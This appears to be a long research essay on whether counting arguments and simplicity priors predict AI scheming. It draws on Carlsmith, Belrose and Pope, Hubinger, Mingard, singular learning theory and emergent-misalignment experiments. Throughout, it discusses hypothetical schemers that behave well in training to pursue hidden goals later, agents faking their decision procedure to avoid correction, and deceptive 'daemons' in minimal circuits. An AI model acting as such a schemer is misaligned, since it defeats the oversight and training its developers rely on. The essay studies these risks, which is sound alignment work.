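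Carlsmith does give weight to a weaker argument, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't produce one. The number of ways still matters here. Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model plays along with training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that depends on one odd goal. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal", and wonders whether scheming seems likely to him only because the people around him take it so seriously.

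### The same argument applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody about overfitting. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, as a student might memorise the answers to last year's exam. The parody has the same four steps.

1. To do well on new inputs, a network has to implement a fairly specific function.
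2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs that it has not seen.
3. So among the networks that fit the training data, more overfit than generalise.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

Their example is an experiment in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 such numbers, so there are 100 million possible pairs, and the sum can take 19,999 values, from 0 to 19,998. A function here assigns one of these values to every pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set had 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 functions, or about 10^430,096,561, answer all of them correctly.

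Hardly any of these functions are good at addition. One picked at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems right. Belrose and Pope's software rounded the share that gets more than half of them right to zero, but a calculation using logarithms puts it at roughly one in 10^185,000,000. By the parody's reasoning, the trained network should have failed on new problems, but it generalised to them.

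If every function is equally likely, as the parody assumes, the answer to one problem carries no information about the answer to any other. After 992 correct examples, or after 99 million, the chance of getting the next problem right is still one in 19,999. Nothing could learn from examples under that assumption, so whenever a network does, training isn't picking evenly among the functions that fit. Belrose and Pope add that, by the same counting argument, larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more of the bad functions, but in practice wider networks usually generalise better.

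Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails in the same way. A network can overfit in many ways and still do well in training, so the same reasoning implies that we should take overfitting seriously until someone explains why it won't happen. Many machine learning researchers did take it seriously, but Belrose and Pope point to extensive evidence that large networks generalise anyway. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

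One reader objected that networks avoid overfitting today partly because people spent years finding methods that prevent it. Someone without those methods would have been right to worry about overfitting, and nobody has had the same practice at preventing scheming. This seems a fair defence of the hazy argument, which requires only that a possibility get some weight until there is a reason to dismiss it. It doesn't support the strict argument, because if all functions were equally likely, no method could have prevented overfitting.

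### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possible outcome unless there is a reason to think some are more likely. The principle seems right for coins and dice because people design them to behave that way. Even with dice, the probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If a die were equally likely to come to rest at any angle, it would often end up balanced on a corner. At the other extreme, one can list just two outcomes, "it happens" and "it doesn't", and give any event a probability of one half.

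Bertrand's paradox is the classic example of the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Choose the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint lands on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
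- Choose a radius at random, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than half a radius from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, and this smaller circle has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

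The methods disagree because each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity. The question has no answer until someone says how the chord is chosen. Belrose and Pope cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who says the most common response to such paradoxes is probably to reject the principle of indifference altogether. Huemer himself would keep the principle for whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. That might permit counting an AI's possible goals, but only if its goals explain its behaviour and are not just a convenient summary of it.

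In May 2026 another writer restated the objection in terms of Bertrand's paradox. The writer argues that counting possible AIs by their goals is like projecting very complicated objects onto a simple map, which distorts their proportions, just as a Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. On this view, two people who disagree about what AIs will probably want may actually disagree about which map to use, and they would do better to argue about how training selects models.

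A commenter replied that the choice of map hardly matters, because friendly AIs would occupy a tiny share of almost any map. The writer pointed out that this is also a counting argument, this time over maps, and is open to the same objection. The commenter then proposed a more concrete count, over every possible setting of the weights in an enormous transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Some settings would make it superintelligent, and the commenter argued that surely only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly.

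The writer accepted this as a more reasonable starting point, but answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Evolution nevertheless produces legs again and again. We don't know whether training can produce friendliness as reliably as evolution produces legs, and we can't find out by counting possible networks.

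By the end, the two disagreed less. The commenter agreed that nearly all the work is in figuring out how training changes the initial odds. The writer granted that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how people actually train these systems. This view is milder than Belrose and Pope's and seems about right, because a count sets the initial odds and the result then depends on how training selects among the models.

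### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that counting functions, as they did, is never sound, and that one has to count programs or settings of a network's weights instead. A function is only a list of answers, while a computer or network holds something that computes those answers. Many different programs or weight settings can compute the same function.

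Suppose that every program is stored in a file of 100,000 bits and that all files are equally likely. The computer reads a file from the beginning, stops at the end of the program, and ignores the rest. If a program is L bits long, the other 100,000 − L bits can be anything, so 2^(100,000 − L) of the 2^100,000 possible files contain that program. Its share is therefore 2^−L, which is the simplicity prior. Shorter programs get a larger share because they leave more bits unused, even though the setup includes no explicit preference for them.

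If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, then 2^99,000 files contain it. A program that memorises the training set has to store a table of 992 problems, with about 27 bits for each pair of numbers and 14 for the answer. That takes about 40,500 bits, so roughly 2^59,500 files contain such a table. Files that add therefore outnumber files that memorise by about 2^39,500 to one. The functions that dominated Belrose and Pope's count don't appear at all, because they are too long to fit in the file. A typical one has no pattern, so writing it down takes 179 megabytes, or about 1.4 billion bits.

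So a count of programs correctly predicts generalisation, but it is less decisive about small exceptions. A program might add correctly except on one pair of numbers that wasn't in the training set. Specifying the pair and the wrong answer takes about 41 bits, and the code for handling an exception takes another c bits. Each such program therefore has 2^−(41 + c) times as many files as plain addition. But there are about 2^41 possible exceptions, so together these programs have 2^−c times as many files as plain addition, which is about a millionth if c is 20 and an eighth if c is 3. An AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take power is also following a rule with an exception.

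Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, thinks the argument for scheming holds even though the parody fails. He calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A program that contains only "the goal is", and takes whatever stray bits come next as its goal, would be shorter than one that contains "the goal is helpfulness". If a goal takes 100 bits to specify, the stray bits can encode 2^100 different goals. Nearly all of these would lead a capable planner to scheme, and so to get high reward.

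Memorising has no such advantage. A schemer's goal can be left to chance because almost any goal will do, but all 992 answers in a memorising program's table have to be right. On this view, Belrose and Pope's parody copies the wording of the counting argument but lacks the feature the argument depends on.

A schemer needs code for long-term planning and deception, which uses up bits. Byrnes agrees that this is a reason to doubt that a network will have those abilities. But he thinks that anyone who asks what a very powerful AI will want has already assumed that training produced those abilities, so the bits are no longer a reason to expect an honest model. He also grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against scheming, though possibly very little.

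### What the count of programs assumes

Another reader of the essay asked, if we are weighting models by simplicity, "what work is being done by counting, as such?" Suppose a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still estimate it, because values close to 0.6 are far more probable than the others. The reply was that one can always multiply the number of possibilities by how probable each one is, and that everyone who makes counting arguments has a weighting like this in mind. That is true, but then the weighting needs a defence, and the fact that there are a great many schemers doesn't justify it.

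Belrose objected in the discussion that calling Hubinger's method indifference is misleading. No probability distribution can give every infinite string of bits the same positive probability, and the method gives short programs exponentially more weight. Hubinger answered that the indifference is between 0 and 1 at each bit, and that the extra weight for short programs follows from this. Both are right about the mathematics, but the substantial assumption is about the machine that reads the bits. The machine determines which programs are short, and short programs get extra weight only because it ignores any bits that come after them.

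Trained networks may not resemble a machine that runs programs of different lengths. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that starts from a prior over programs and updates it on evidence. In their essay, Belrose and Pope describe it as purely theoretical and say that neural networks look nothing like it. SGD adjusts the weights of one network rather than choosing among programs of different lengths, and nothing in a network corresponds to the point where a program ends and the unused bits begin.

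Hubinger doesn't claim the comparison is exact. He uses programs because they are easy to reason about, and thinks they capture some facts about how networks generalise but get others badly wrong. His main point is that networks do generalise, so any decent way of counting has to predict that they will, and counting functions doesn't. This is a good reason to reject the count of functions, but not to trust the count of programs about scheming, because many different priors would also predict generalisation and could still give schemers different probabilities.

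Counting weight settings would be closer to what SGD does, but is hard to do. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger counts "essentially only one" model of a certain honest type. A critic pointed out that this can't be a count of weight settings, since many settings produce each behaviour. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network does, and a layer of 1,000 units can be reordered in about 10^2,567 ways. When someone at the talk asked whether he was counting behaviours or weights, Hubinger said that the two don't match one to one but are pretty close. The addition example suggests that the two counts can differ greatly.

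If weight settings are what matter, the claim that more of them produce schemers than honest models is empirical, and Belrose thinks it could easily be false. Hubinger would welcome a count based on the mathematics of very wide networks with random weights, which researchers understand fairly well, but he says it is difficult to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties.

### A coin at the end of the level

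One reader of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites an experiment as evidence that training can determine which goal a network learns. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. The network could have learned any of an enormous number of strange goals that also fit the new data, but it learned to go for the coin, presumably because the alternatives were more complicated.

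Byrnes replies that the CoinRun network was nowhere near capable of scheming. It acted directly on whatever goal it had, so moving the coin revealed whether that goal was to go right or to get the coin. A schemer that wanted paperclips would get the coin wherever the experimenters put it, because doing well in training would be the best way to get paperclips later. More varied training data can't expose a schemer's goal, because it would behave the same way in training whatever its goal was. Byrnes concedes that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger if there are other reasons to think that this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

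For decision theory, CoinRun looks like the better guide. A network that reasons causally will normally act on that reasoning, so it will defect against a copy of itself if training includes a twin dilemma. Training on a few of these dilemmas could therefore reveal which procedure the network has, and change it. The exception is the agent that Mallen describes, which fakes a decision theory so that training won't remove its own. Such an agent would already have to be a schemer, or close to one.

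### Counting causal and evidential procedures

There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to answer 20 Newcomb-like problems that training didn't cover, each with two possible acts. If CDT and EDT disagree about all 20, one of these ways is CDT's, one is EDT's, and the others follow neither theory consistently. Only 211 ways agree with CDT on at least 18 of the problems, and only 211 agree with EDT on at least 18. The two counts are equal because reversing every answer turns one set into the other. If all functions from problems to acts were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have no recognisable decision theory.

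That count assumed that each theory comes with fixed beliefs, and the result changes if the beliefs can vary. Suppose all 20 problems are twin prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs given at the beginning, where CDT always defects and EDT cooperates only if the chance of a match is above three quarters. An EDT agent could produce any of the 1,048,576 patterns, given suitable beliefs about each dilemma, while CDT can produce only one. Someone could present this as a counting argument for EDT with odds of a million to one. It has the same form as the argument for scheming, with beliefs in place of goals.

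Even if we accepted those odds, we couldn't predict whether the network will cooperate with its copy, because the answer depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely, as in Bertrand's problem of random chords. If all the patterns are equally likely, an EDT agent cooperates in any given dilemma with probability 1/2. If the agent's estimate of the probability that its copy will match it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the agent cooperates with probability 1/4. If the agent itself treats every possible cooperation rate as equally likely, it never cooperates, as in the Kimi write-up.

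Counting programs gives odds of 2^(L_C − L_E) in favour of EDT, where L_C and L_E are the lengths of the CDT and EDT programs. These are the same odds that the simplicity prior gives, and it is just as uncertain which program is shorter. Counting also takes into account that a procedure may have many implementations. If there are a thousand different EDT programs of a given length and only one CDT program of that length, this adds about ten bits in favour of EDT. But we can't read the number of implementations off the formulas either.

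One can also try Byrnes's trick with the unset goal on decision theories. A program could contain routines for both CDT and EDT and use a stray bit to select between them. Half of its files would then follow CDT and half would follow EDT. The trick produces enormous odds for scheming because nearly every setting of the stray bits leads to the same strategy. Here the bit has only two settings, and each leads to a different theory, so neither has a majority.

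Mixed procedures also get a share of the files. A program might use CDT in general but cooperate with anything it recognises as a copy of itself. If the world model already contains the concept of a copy, this exception might take only a few dozen bits, or fewer if the program has other uses for the same code. As with the exceptions in the addition example, many such mixtures are possible, and together they could add up to a sizeable share. We therefore can't be sure from a count of programs that the network will have a pure version of either theory.

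A count of weight settings would come closest to what training searches through. Reordering units doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the settings for CDT and for EDT by about the same amount. The comparison depends on how much freedom each procedure leaves in the weights, as in the volume measure of Urdshals and colleagues. If a CDT network needs exact values for ten 16-bit weights and an EDT network works with any values for them, there are 2^160 times as many settings for EDT. If the CDT network is the one with ten free weights, the same ratio favors CDT. The result could therefore depend on a few weights among billions, and we have no idea which procedure it would favor.

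The count would also require a rule for assigning settings to theories. Cooperation with a twin isn't enough, because FDT cooperates too, and so does a network that has learned to be nice to copies. Even a perfect count would predict what SGD finds only if SGD were about equally likely to end at any of the settings that fit the data.

Counting the results of training would be more informative. An experimenter could train a hundred small networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then have each play against a copy of itself for the first time. If 80 cooperated, that would be a direct estimate of how often this kind of training leads to cooperation, including the effect of any bias SGD has. The estimate would hold only for that architecture and data, and it wouldn't show whether the 80 networks cooperate for evidential reasons.

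## What is known about the simplicity bias of neural networks

Researchers have done this kind of counting with small networks, on tasks much simpler than a game against a copy. They find that networks favour simple functions, even when simplicity is measured without reference to the network. Whether that supports a forecast about decision procedures depends on what the measures count and how strong the bias is.

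### Functions from random weights

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that take seven binary inputs and answer 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a network's function can be written as a string of 128 bits, which lists its answers in a fixed order. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38.

To measure the bias, researchers set every weight of a ten-layer network at random, recorded the string of its outputs, and repeated this 100 million times without any training. They then compared each string's frequency with its Lempel–Ziv complexity, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Lempel–Ziv complexity is based on a compression method that reads a string from left to right and looks for new patterns. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, while a string made by tossing coins usually scores high.

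Some simple functions came up very often. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 100 million draws would be less than one in 10^22. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. For seven inputs, the most common function would then turn up about once in 89 draws.

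The results fit what people call the coding bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability the function can have. Complex functions therefore cannot be common, but a simple function may still be rare because the bound sets no minimum probability.

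This is a version of the Levin bound, which Carlsmith suspects is true by definition. The experiment largely rules this out, at least for these networks. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks with tanh activation by drawing the starting weights from a wider normal distribution. Each string's Lempel–Ziv score stayed the same while its frequency changed, so the link between the two can't be true by definition. The measured frequencies are better evidence than the bound, which doesn't give the constants or guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

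A function can also have a short program and still be complex for a network. Mingard's thesis analyses a simplified network that corresponds exactly to a type of logical formula. Each formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", and each condition joins some of the inputs by "and". These networks strongly favour functions with short formulas and can't learn functions that need long ones. Parity takes one line of Python, but for seven inputs its shortest formula of this type has 64 conditions, each mentioning all seven inputs. This may help explain why gradient descent did so badly on parity in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. The formulas are also shallow, so the networks may partly favour shallow or fast computation, which is a separate hypothesis.

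### How strong the bias has to be

Mingard and colleagues varied σ_w, the spread of the starting weights. Networks with σ_w = 8 had the weakest simplicity bias they tested. These networks generalised badly, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

The number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. If each function of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−αK), all the functions of that complexity together have a weight of about 2^((1−α)K). When α is 1, every level of complexity gets the same total weight. When α is 0.9, the functions of complexity 120 together get about a thousand times as much weight as those of complexity 20. At σ_w = 1, Mingard and colleagues found that the total was nearly the same at every level, so α was close to 1. At σ_w = 8, most of the weight was on complex functions.

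They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks uniformly at random among them does no better than chance on the test half. The σ_w = 1 networks did much better than the σ_w = 8 networks when the target function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex. In a related test with 100 training inputs, the solutions in 10,000 samples at σ_w = 1 had complexities of about 70 or less, while those in 10,000 samples at σ_w = 8 had complexities of about 70 or more. Only the spread of the starting weights differed between the two settings, since the data and architecture were the same.

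This is the closest available result to a measurement of β, which is how strongly training favours shorter procedures. A value near 1 would support the forecast. The measurement is hard to apply, partly because K describes a complete table of answers, whereas the forecast concerns the length of the procedure that produces them. Two procedures with the same table have the same K, even if one is longer. Another difficulty is that the bias can favour the wrong rule. The σ_w = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target.

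### From random weights to trained networks

Suppose a network were trained by drawing random weights until some of them fit the data, though nobody does this in practice. Each function that fits would come up in proportion to its frequency among random weights, so the simplicity bias would carry over unchanged. In Bayesian terms, these frequencies are the prior, and the procedure samples from the posterior, the distribution that results from updating the prior on the data.

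*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2021) compared this ideal with SGD and found that, for many datasets and architectures, the two reach each function equally often to a first approximation. The results of the later experiment on seven-input functions are consistent with this. Mingard and colleagues used the prior to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and the prediction matched the main trends in 1,000 trained networks. They couldn't do the same calculation for image classifiers, which are too large, but they found that a wider spread of starting weights or more layers made classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs generalise worse, as the theory suggests.

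Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strong version of this idea, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is "likely false" for real networks. They endorse a weaker version, in which training chooses among separate regions of good weights roughly in proportion to their size, but does not sample fairly within a region. According to Mingard's thesis, the near-Bayesian result breaks down mainly in feature learning, where a network develops new internal representations of its inputs during training. Language models presumably do a lot of this. Mingard and colleagues also suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias. The near-Bayesian result is therefore least secure for the models that the forecast is about.

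### Poisoned networks

Neural networks can represent solutions that fit the training set but generalise badly, so the limits of their architecture can't be the only reason they generalise. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by searching for such solutions deliberately. They "poisoned" the training objective by adding a term that rewards wrong answers on a second set of examples, while the network still had to get the training set right.

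A small network trained normally to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral classified 98.5 per cent of the test points correctly. Poisoned training was then started from many places along the path that SGD had taken. Close to every one, it found weights that fit the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on test points, where guessing gets 50. On photographs of house numbers, normal training reached 97.1 per cent test accuracy and poisoned training 28.2 per cent, though both networks had the same architecture and starting weights and got every training example right.

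The bias is real, and the architecture matters because it affects how large a region of weight space each solution occupies, though it doesn't exclude bad solutions. Huang and colleagues measured the region around each solution in which the training loss stays low. On images of house numbers, the regions around good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times larger than those around bad ones. Ratios this large are normal with many weights, since a region that is 1 per cent wider in each of a million directions has about 10^4,321 times the volume. Thirteen different training methods all generalised far better than a linear model of comparable size, which is why Huang and colleagues credit the shape of the loss more than the choice of optimiser.

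A large region often goes with a simple solution, but not always. In another test by Huang and colleagues, the network had to separate rings of red and blue dots that a circle could divide. Training found the circle when the gap between the inner rings was wide. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the circle still separated the dots and was just as easy to describe, but a small change in the weights would now have misclassified many of them. Training instead found irregular boundaries, which took longer to describe but tolerated imprecise weights. These boundaries picked out individual red dots and stayed well away from most of the blue ones.

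Solutions that generalise well can also occupy little volume in weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) confirmed that poisoned solutions usually occupy less volume than those found by ordinary training on two standard image datasets, even when poisoned examples make up only about 3 per cent of the training set. The paper also compared networks trained on all 60,000 images of handwritten digits with networks trained on only 600. Both fit the 600 images, but the networks trained only on those images generalised much worse and occupied far more volume among the weights that fit them. Training would almost never find the better solutions without the additional data, which shrinks the volume of bad solutions faster than that of good ones. In some cases with spirals and modular arithmetic, however, the solutions that training found occupied less volume than the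 alternatives.

Newcomb-like problems probably make up a tiny share of most training data, so the comparison with 600 images seems more relevant than the one with 60,000. With so few examples, the solution that occupies the most parameter space may be a crude one that fits them but fails elsewhere, rather than any decision theory.

The solution that training finds also depends on the starting weights. According to *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), ordinary SGD ends at solutions that generalise badly if it starts from specially constructed weights, which can be made without the correct labels. Nobody starts a real training run from such weights by accident, but a developer who trains a language model to act as an agent starts from weights already trained on an enormous amount of text. Experiments that start from random weights give little evidence about which solutions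 are easy to reach from there.

One could still try to compare decision procedures by volume, but the available estimates are imprecise. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that randomly drawn weights would behave like a small trained language model, Pythia 31M, with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. They calculate that the standard method's estimates are usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and they don't know how accurate their improved method is. Carlsmith's 50 bits are about 15 orders of magnitude, so an advantage of that size would be far too small to detect.

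### Degenerate solutions and error correction

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that explains what Bayesian learning counts as simple when a model has many redundant weights, as neural networks do. The central result is a formula due to the statistician Sumio Watanabe. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, apply it to the weights near one solution, w*:

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n + O(log log n)

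Here n is the number of training examples, and L_n(w*) is the average loss per example, which measures how badly the solution fits. The learning coefficient λ measures the solution's complexity. The last term covers corrections that grow more slowly than log n. The region's probability under the Bayesian posterior is proportional to e^(−F_n), where F_n is the free energy, so a lower free energy means a higher probability.

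Like the two-part code, this adds a penalty for bad fit to a penalty for complexity, but here the complexity penalty grows with the amount of data. Suppose two solutions fit equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 2. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds in favour of the simpler one are n² to one, which is a million to one after 1,000 examples and a trillion to one after a million. Any constant that comes from the choice of language would therefore matter less as the data grows, unlike under a simplicity prior over programs. But the choice of language can still matter through λ, because the geometry in Murfet and Troiani's construction depends on which universal machine runs the programs. They also warn that the smaller terms may matter in practice.

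λ measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as one demands a better fit. If the permitted loss above the minimum is ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A weight that affects the loss in the ordinary way, through its square, adds one half to λ. A weight with no effect adds nothing. In these simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that matter, much like Carlsmith's parameter simplicity. Solutions in neural networks are usually more degenerate than this, meaning that the weights can change in many directions, or combinations of directions, with very little effect on the loss. Urdshals and colleagues prove that λ log n is also the main part of the description length in their volume-based code. So there is a description length that Bayesian learning penalises, but it is not the length of a Python program.

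Murfet and Troiani study programs for a machine that sometimes misreads its own instructions. Suppose it misreads one instruction with probability e. A program that reads the instruction once and relies on the result gives a wrong output with probability e, while a program that reads it three times and takes the majority does so with probability about 3e². If the output may be wrong at most once in 10,000 runs, e can be at most 1 in 10,000 for the first program and about 1 in 173 for the second. The second program works over a much wider range of misreading rates, and this instruction contributes a quarter to λ instead of a half.

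With a million training examples, that difference alone would favour the checking program by about 32 to one. The instructions for checking can be misread too, and they may add more to λ than the check saves. Still, the program with fewer instructions isn't necessarily favoured. It isn't known whether SGD also favours error correction in this way.

The theory also allows the posterior to favour a wrong rule when there are few examples. Suppose a crude rule has an average loss 0.001 higher than the correct rule's and a λ that is lower by 10. The posterior favours the crude rule until there are about 117,000 examples, then switches to the correct one. A network trained on a few thousand dilemmas between copies could be on either side of such a switch.

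*Programs as Singularities* shows that two algorithms with identical outputs can have different learning coefficients (λ), which is its most useful result for decision theory. Bayesian learning can therefore prefer one implementation to another even if they never disagree in training. The forecast depends on this kind of preference, and an experiment that only records functions can't detect it. But nobody has calculated λ for a network that uses CDT and one that uses EDT, so we don't know which of them Bayesian learning would favour.

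### Narrow training and general misbehaviour

Experiments with language models are less precise, but they involve rules that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. A model that is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset, may start to misbehave in unrelated conversations if the dataset consists of insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model could fit the data by writing insecure code and behaving well otherwise, or by behaving badly in general, and it often ends up closer to the general rule. One possible explanation is that the general rule is simpler because it needs no exception.

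In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps at each stage. They tried 29 schedules, all with one model and one domain. No run fit the training data at least as well while leaving the model better behaved in general.

That suggests the narrow solution is hard to reach, but it may still exist. Huang and colleagues found bad solutions everywhere once they changed the objective, although 13 normal training methods had avoided them. A search that changes only the schedule could easily miss narrow solutions in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some of the bias therefore comes from what the model had already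 learned, which a description length on paper would leave out.

Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that fine-tuning produces a stable general rule. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training caused broad misbehaviour, which a few good examples seemed to remove almost at once. This apparent quick recovery was mostly an effect of response length in the training data. When the responses were equal in length and kept their meaning, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* suggests instead that misbehaviour spreads more readily to prompts that share the structure of the training prompts. If that is right, similarity between tasks explains much of what looks like a preference for simple rules. A model trained to defect against a copy of itself in a pricing game might then defect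 in other pricing games without having become a causal reasoner.

### Testing decision procedures

These experiments concern small Boolean functions, classifiers and narrow fine-tuning. None of them compares two decision procedures that agree on the training data. Repeating the random-weights experiment with decision problems would be easy, but the result would depend on how the experimenter encoded the problems for the network.

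Suppose six of the seven input bits set the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and the seventh indicates whether the opponent is an exact copy that is certain to make the same choice. CDT defects whatever the bits are, so its function is a string of 128 identical answers. EDT cooperates with copies and defects otherwise, so its string has 64 answers of each kind. CDT's function is simpler, and random weights would probably produce it more often.

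In the kitten and parasite problem, suppose six bits describe the survey results and the seventh encodes whether petting the kitten transmits the parasite or is only a symptom of infection. EDT's choice depends only on the survey results, so the half of its output string for one value of the seventh bit is identical to the half for the other. CDT's halves differ whenever the direction of causation changes the best act. Here EDT would probably have the simpler function. A language model reads a description in words instead of either set of bits, and has to work out which facts its choice should depend on.

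## Speed priors and minimal circuits

The experiments with random weights measured how complicated a network's answers were, not how many steps it took to compute them. People who worry about scheming have long hoped that a preference for speed would make schemers less likely, since a schemer has to do extra thinking. If they are right, that preference might also help predict how a network will reason about its copies.

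### An agent inside the smallest circuit

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the question in *Open question* (2018). Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well so far, then relies on it for future predictions. The search may find what Christiano calls a "daemon", an agent with its own aims that predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. In other circumstances, it may make false predictions to serve those aims. Christiano is fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs however long they run, has this problem, but he suspects that the fastest way to solve a problem does not involve a daemon.

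He puts the question in terms of Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates that each combine a few bits into one. He asks whether a minimal circuit, the smallest one that performs a task to a given standard, can be a daemon.

A circuit might use 1,000 gates to predict the weather and another 50 to compute whether predicting well serves its aims. If the answer is yes throughout the task, replacing those 50 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a 1,000-gate circuit that predicts equally well, so the original circuit was not minimal. The smaller circuit also lacks the check that could later have made it predict badly.

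This argument is only an intuition. The two parts of a real circuit could be mixed together, and someone could even scramble them cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could find the gates to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof could not rely on an efficient method for building it. Christiano thinks the question matters little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong simplicity bias, but he values it as a simple version of harder problems.

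### Hubinger's construction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that some natural task probably has a deceptive minimal circuit. He calls a model "deceptive" if it generalises so badly that it does something harmful, whether or not it is scheming.

In his argument, a task is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the probability of starting in each, the available actions, the reward for each action and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

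1. Take a family of tasks, such as labelling images on the basis of some labelled examples, with different examples for each task. Assume that the smallest circuit whose average reward over the family reaches some bound B works by learning. It uses the examples to search for a policy, then runs the policy it has found.
2. Assume that on at least one task in the family, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive policy.
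3. Combine the family into one large task. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, which all have the same probability, and then follows that task's rules. No act leads from one original task to another.
4. Require an average reward of B on the large task. A circuit's average reward on the large task is the same as its average over the family, so exactly the same circuits reach the bound. The smallest of them is therefore the learning circuit from step 1.
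5. This circuit is deceptive on one of the original tasks, and the states of that task are also states of the large task. So there is a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit.

A bound on average reward allows a serious failure on a single task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the family has 1,000 tasks, failing completely on one of them lowers the average by at most 0.001.

Steps 3 to 5 are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the two assumptions. Hubinger defends the second by pointing out that looking for the fastest algorithm is not the fastest way to find an algorithm. A small circuit has to search using little computation, and such a search will probably find simple policies, because these are the easiest to reach. Even if the fastest policies are safe, the ones this search finds may not be.

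One commenter doubts the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but the direct program would be faster if they could find it. The commenter argues that whatever removes a daemon's deliberation from a minimal circuit should also replace the learning with its result.

Hubinger replies that a circuit can store the results for a few tasks in a table, but the table grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. If each task's entry takes 1,000 gates and the learning algorithm takes 10 million, the table is smaller for fewer than 10,000 tasks. The commenter has in mind something between the two, a set of very good heuristics that solve the tasks directly, and Hubinger's reply doesn't rule that out.

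The reply also depends on counting gates instead of time. A program can store a large table and read only the entry it needs, so the table makes it long but not necessarily slow. In a circuit, every gate counts towards the size, even if the answer for a particular input doesn't depend on it. A minimal circuit and a fastest program can therefore be quite different, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

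### Replacing deception with another property

Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception. "Deception" stands for some condition that a policy may meet in a given state, and the proof would work with any other condition. The proof requires only a circuit that is minimal for the family and meets the condition on at least one task, so it doesn't use the assumption about learning either.

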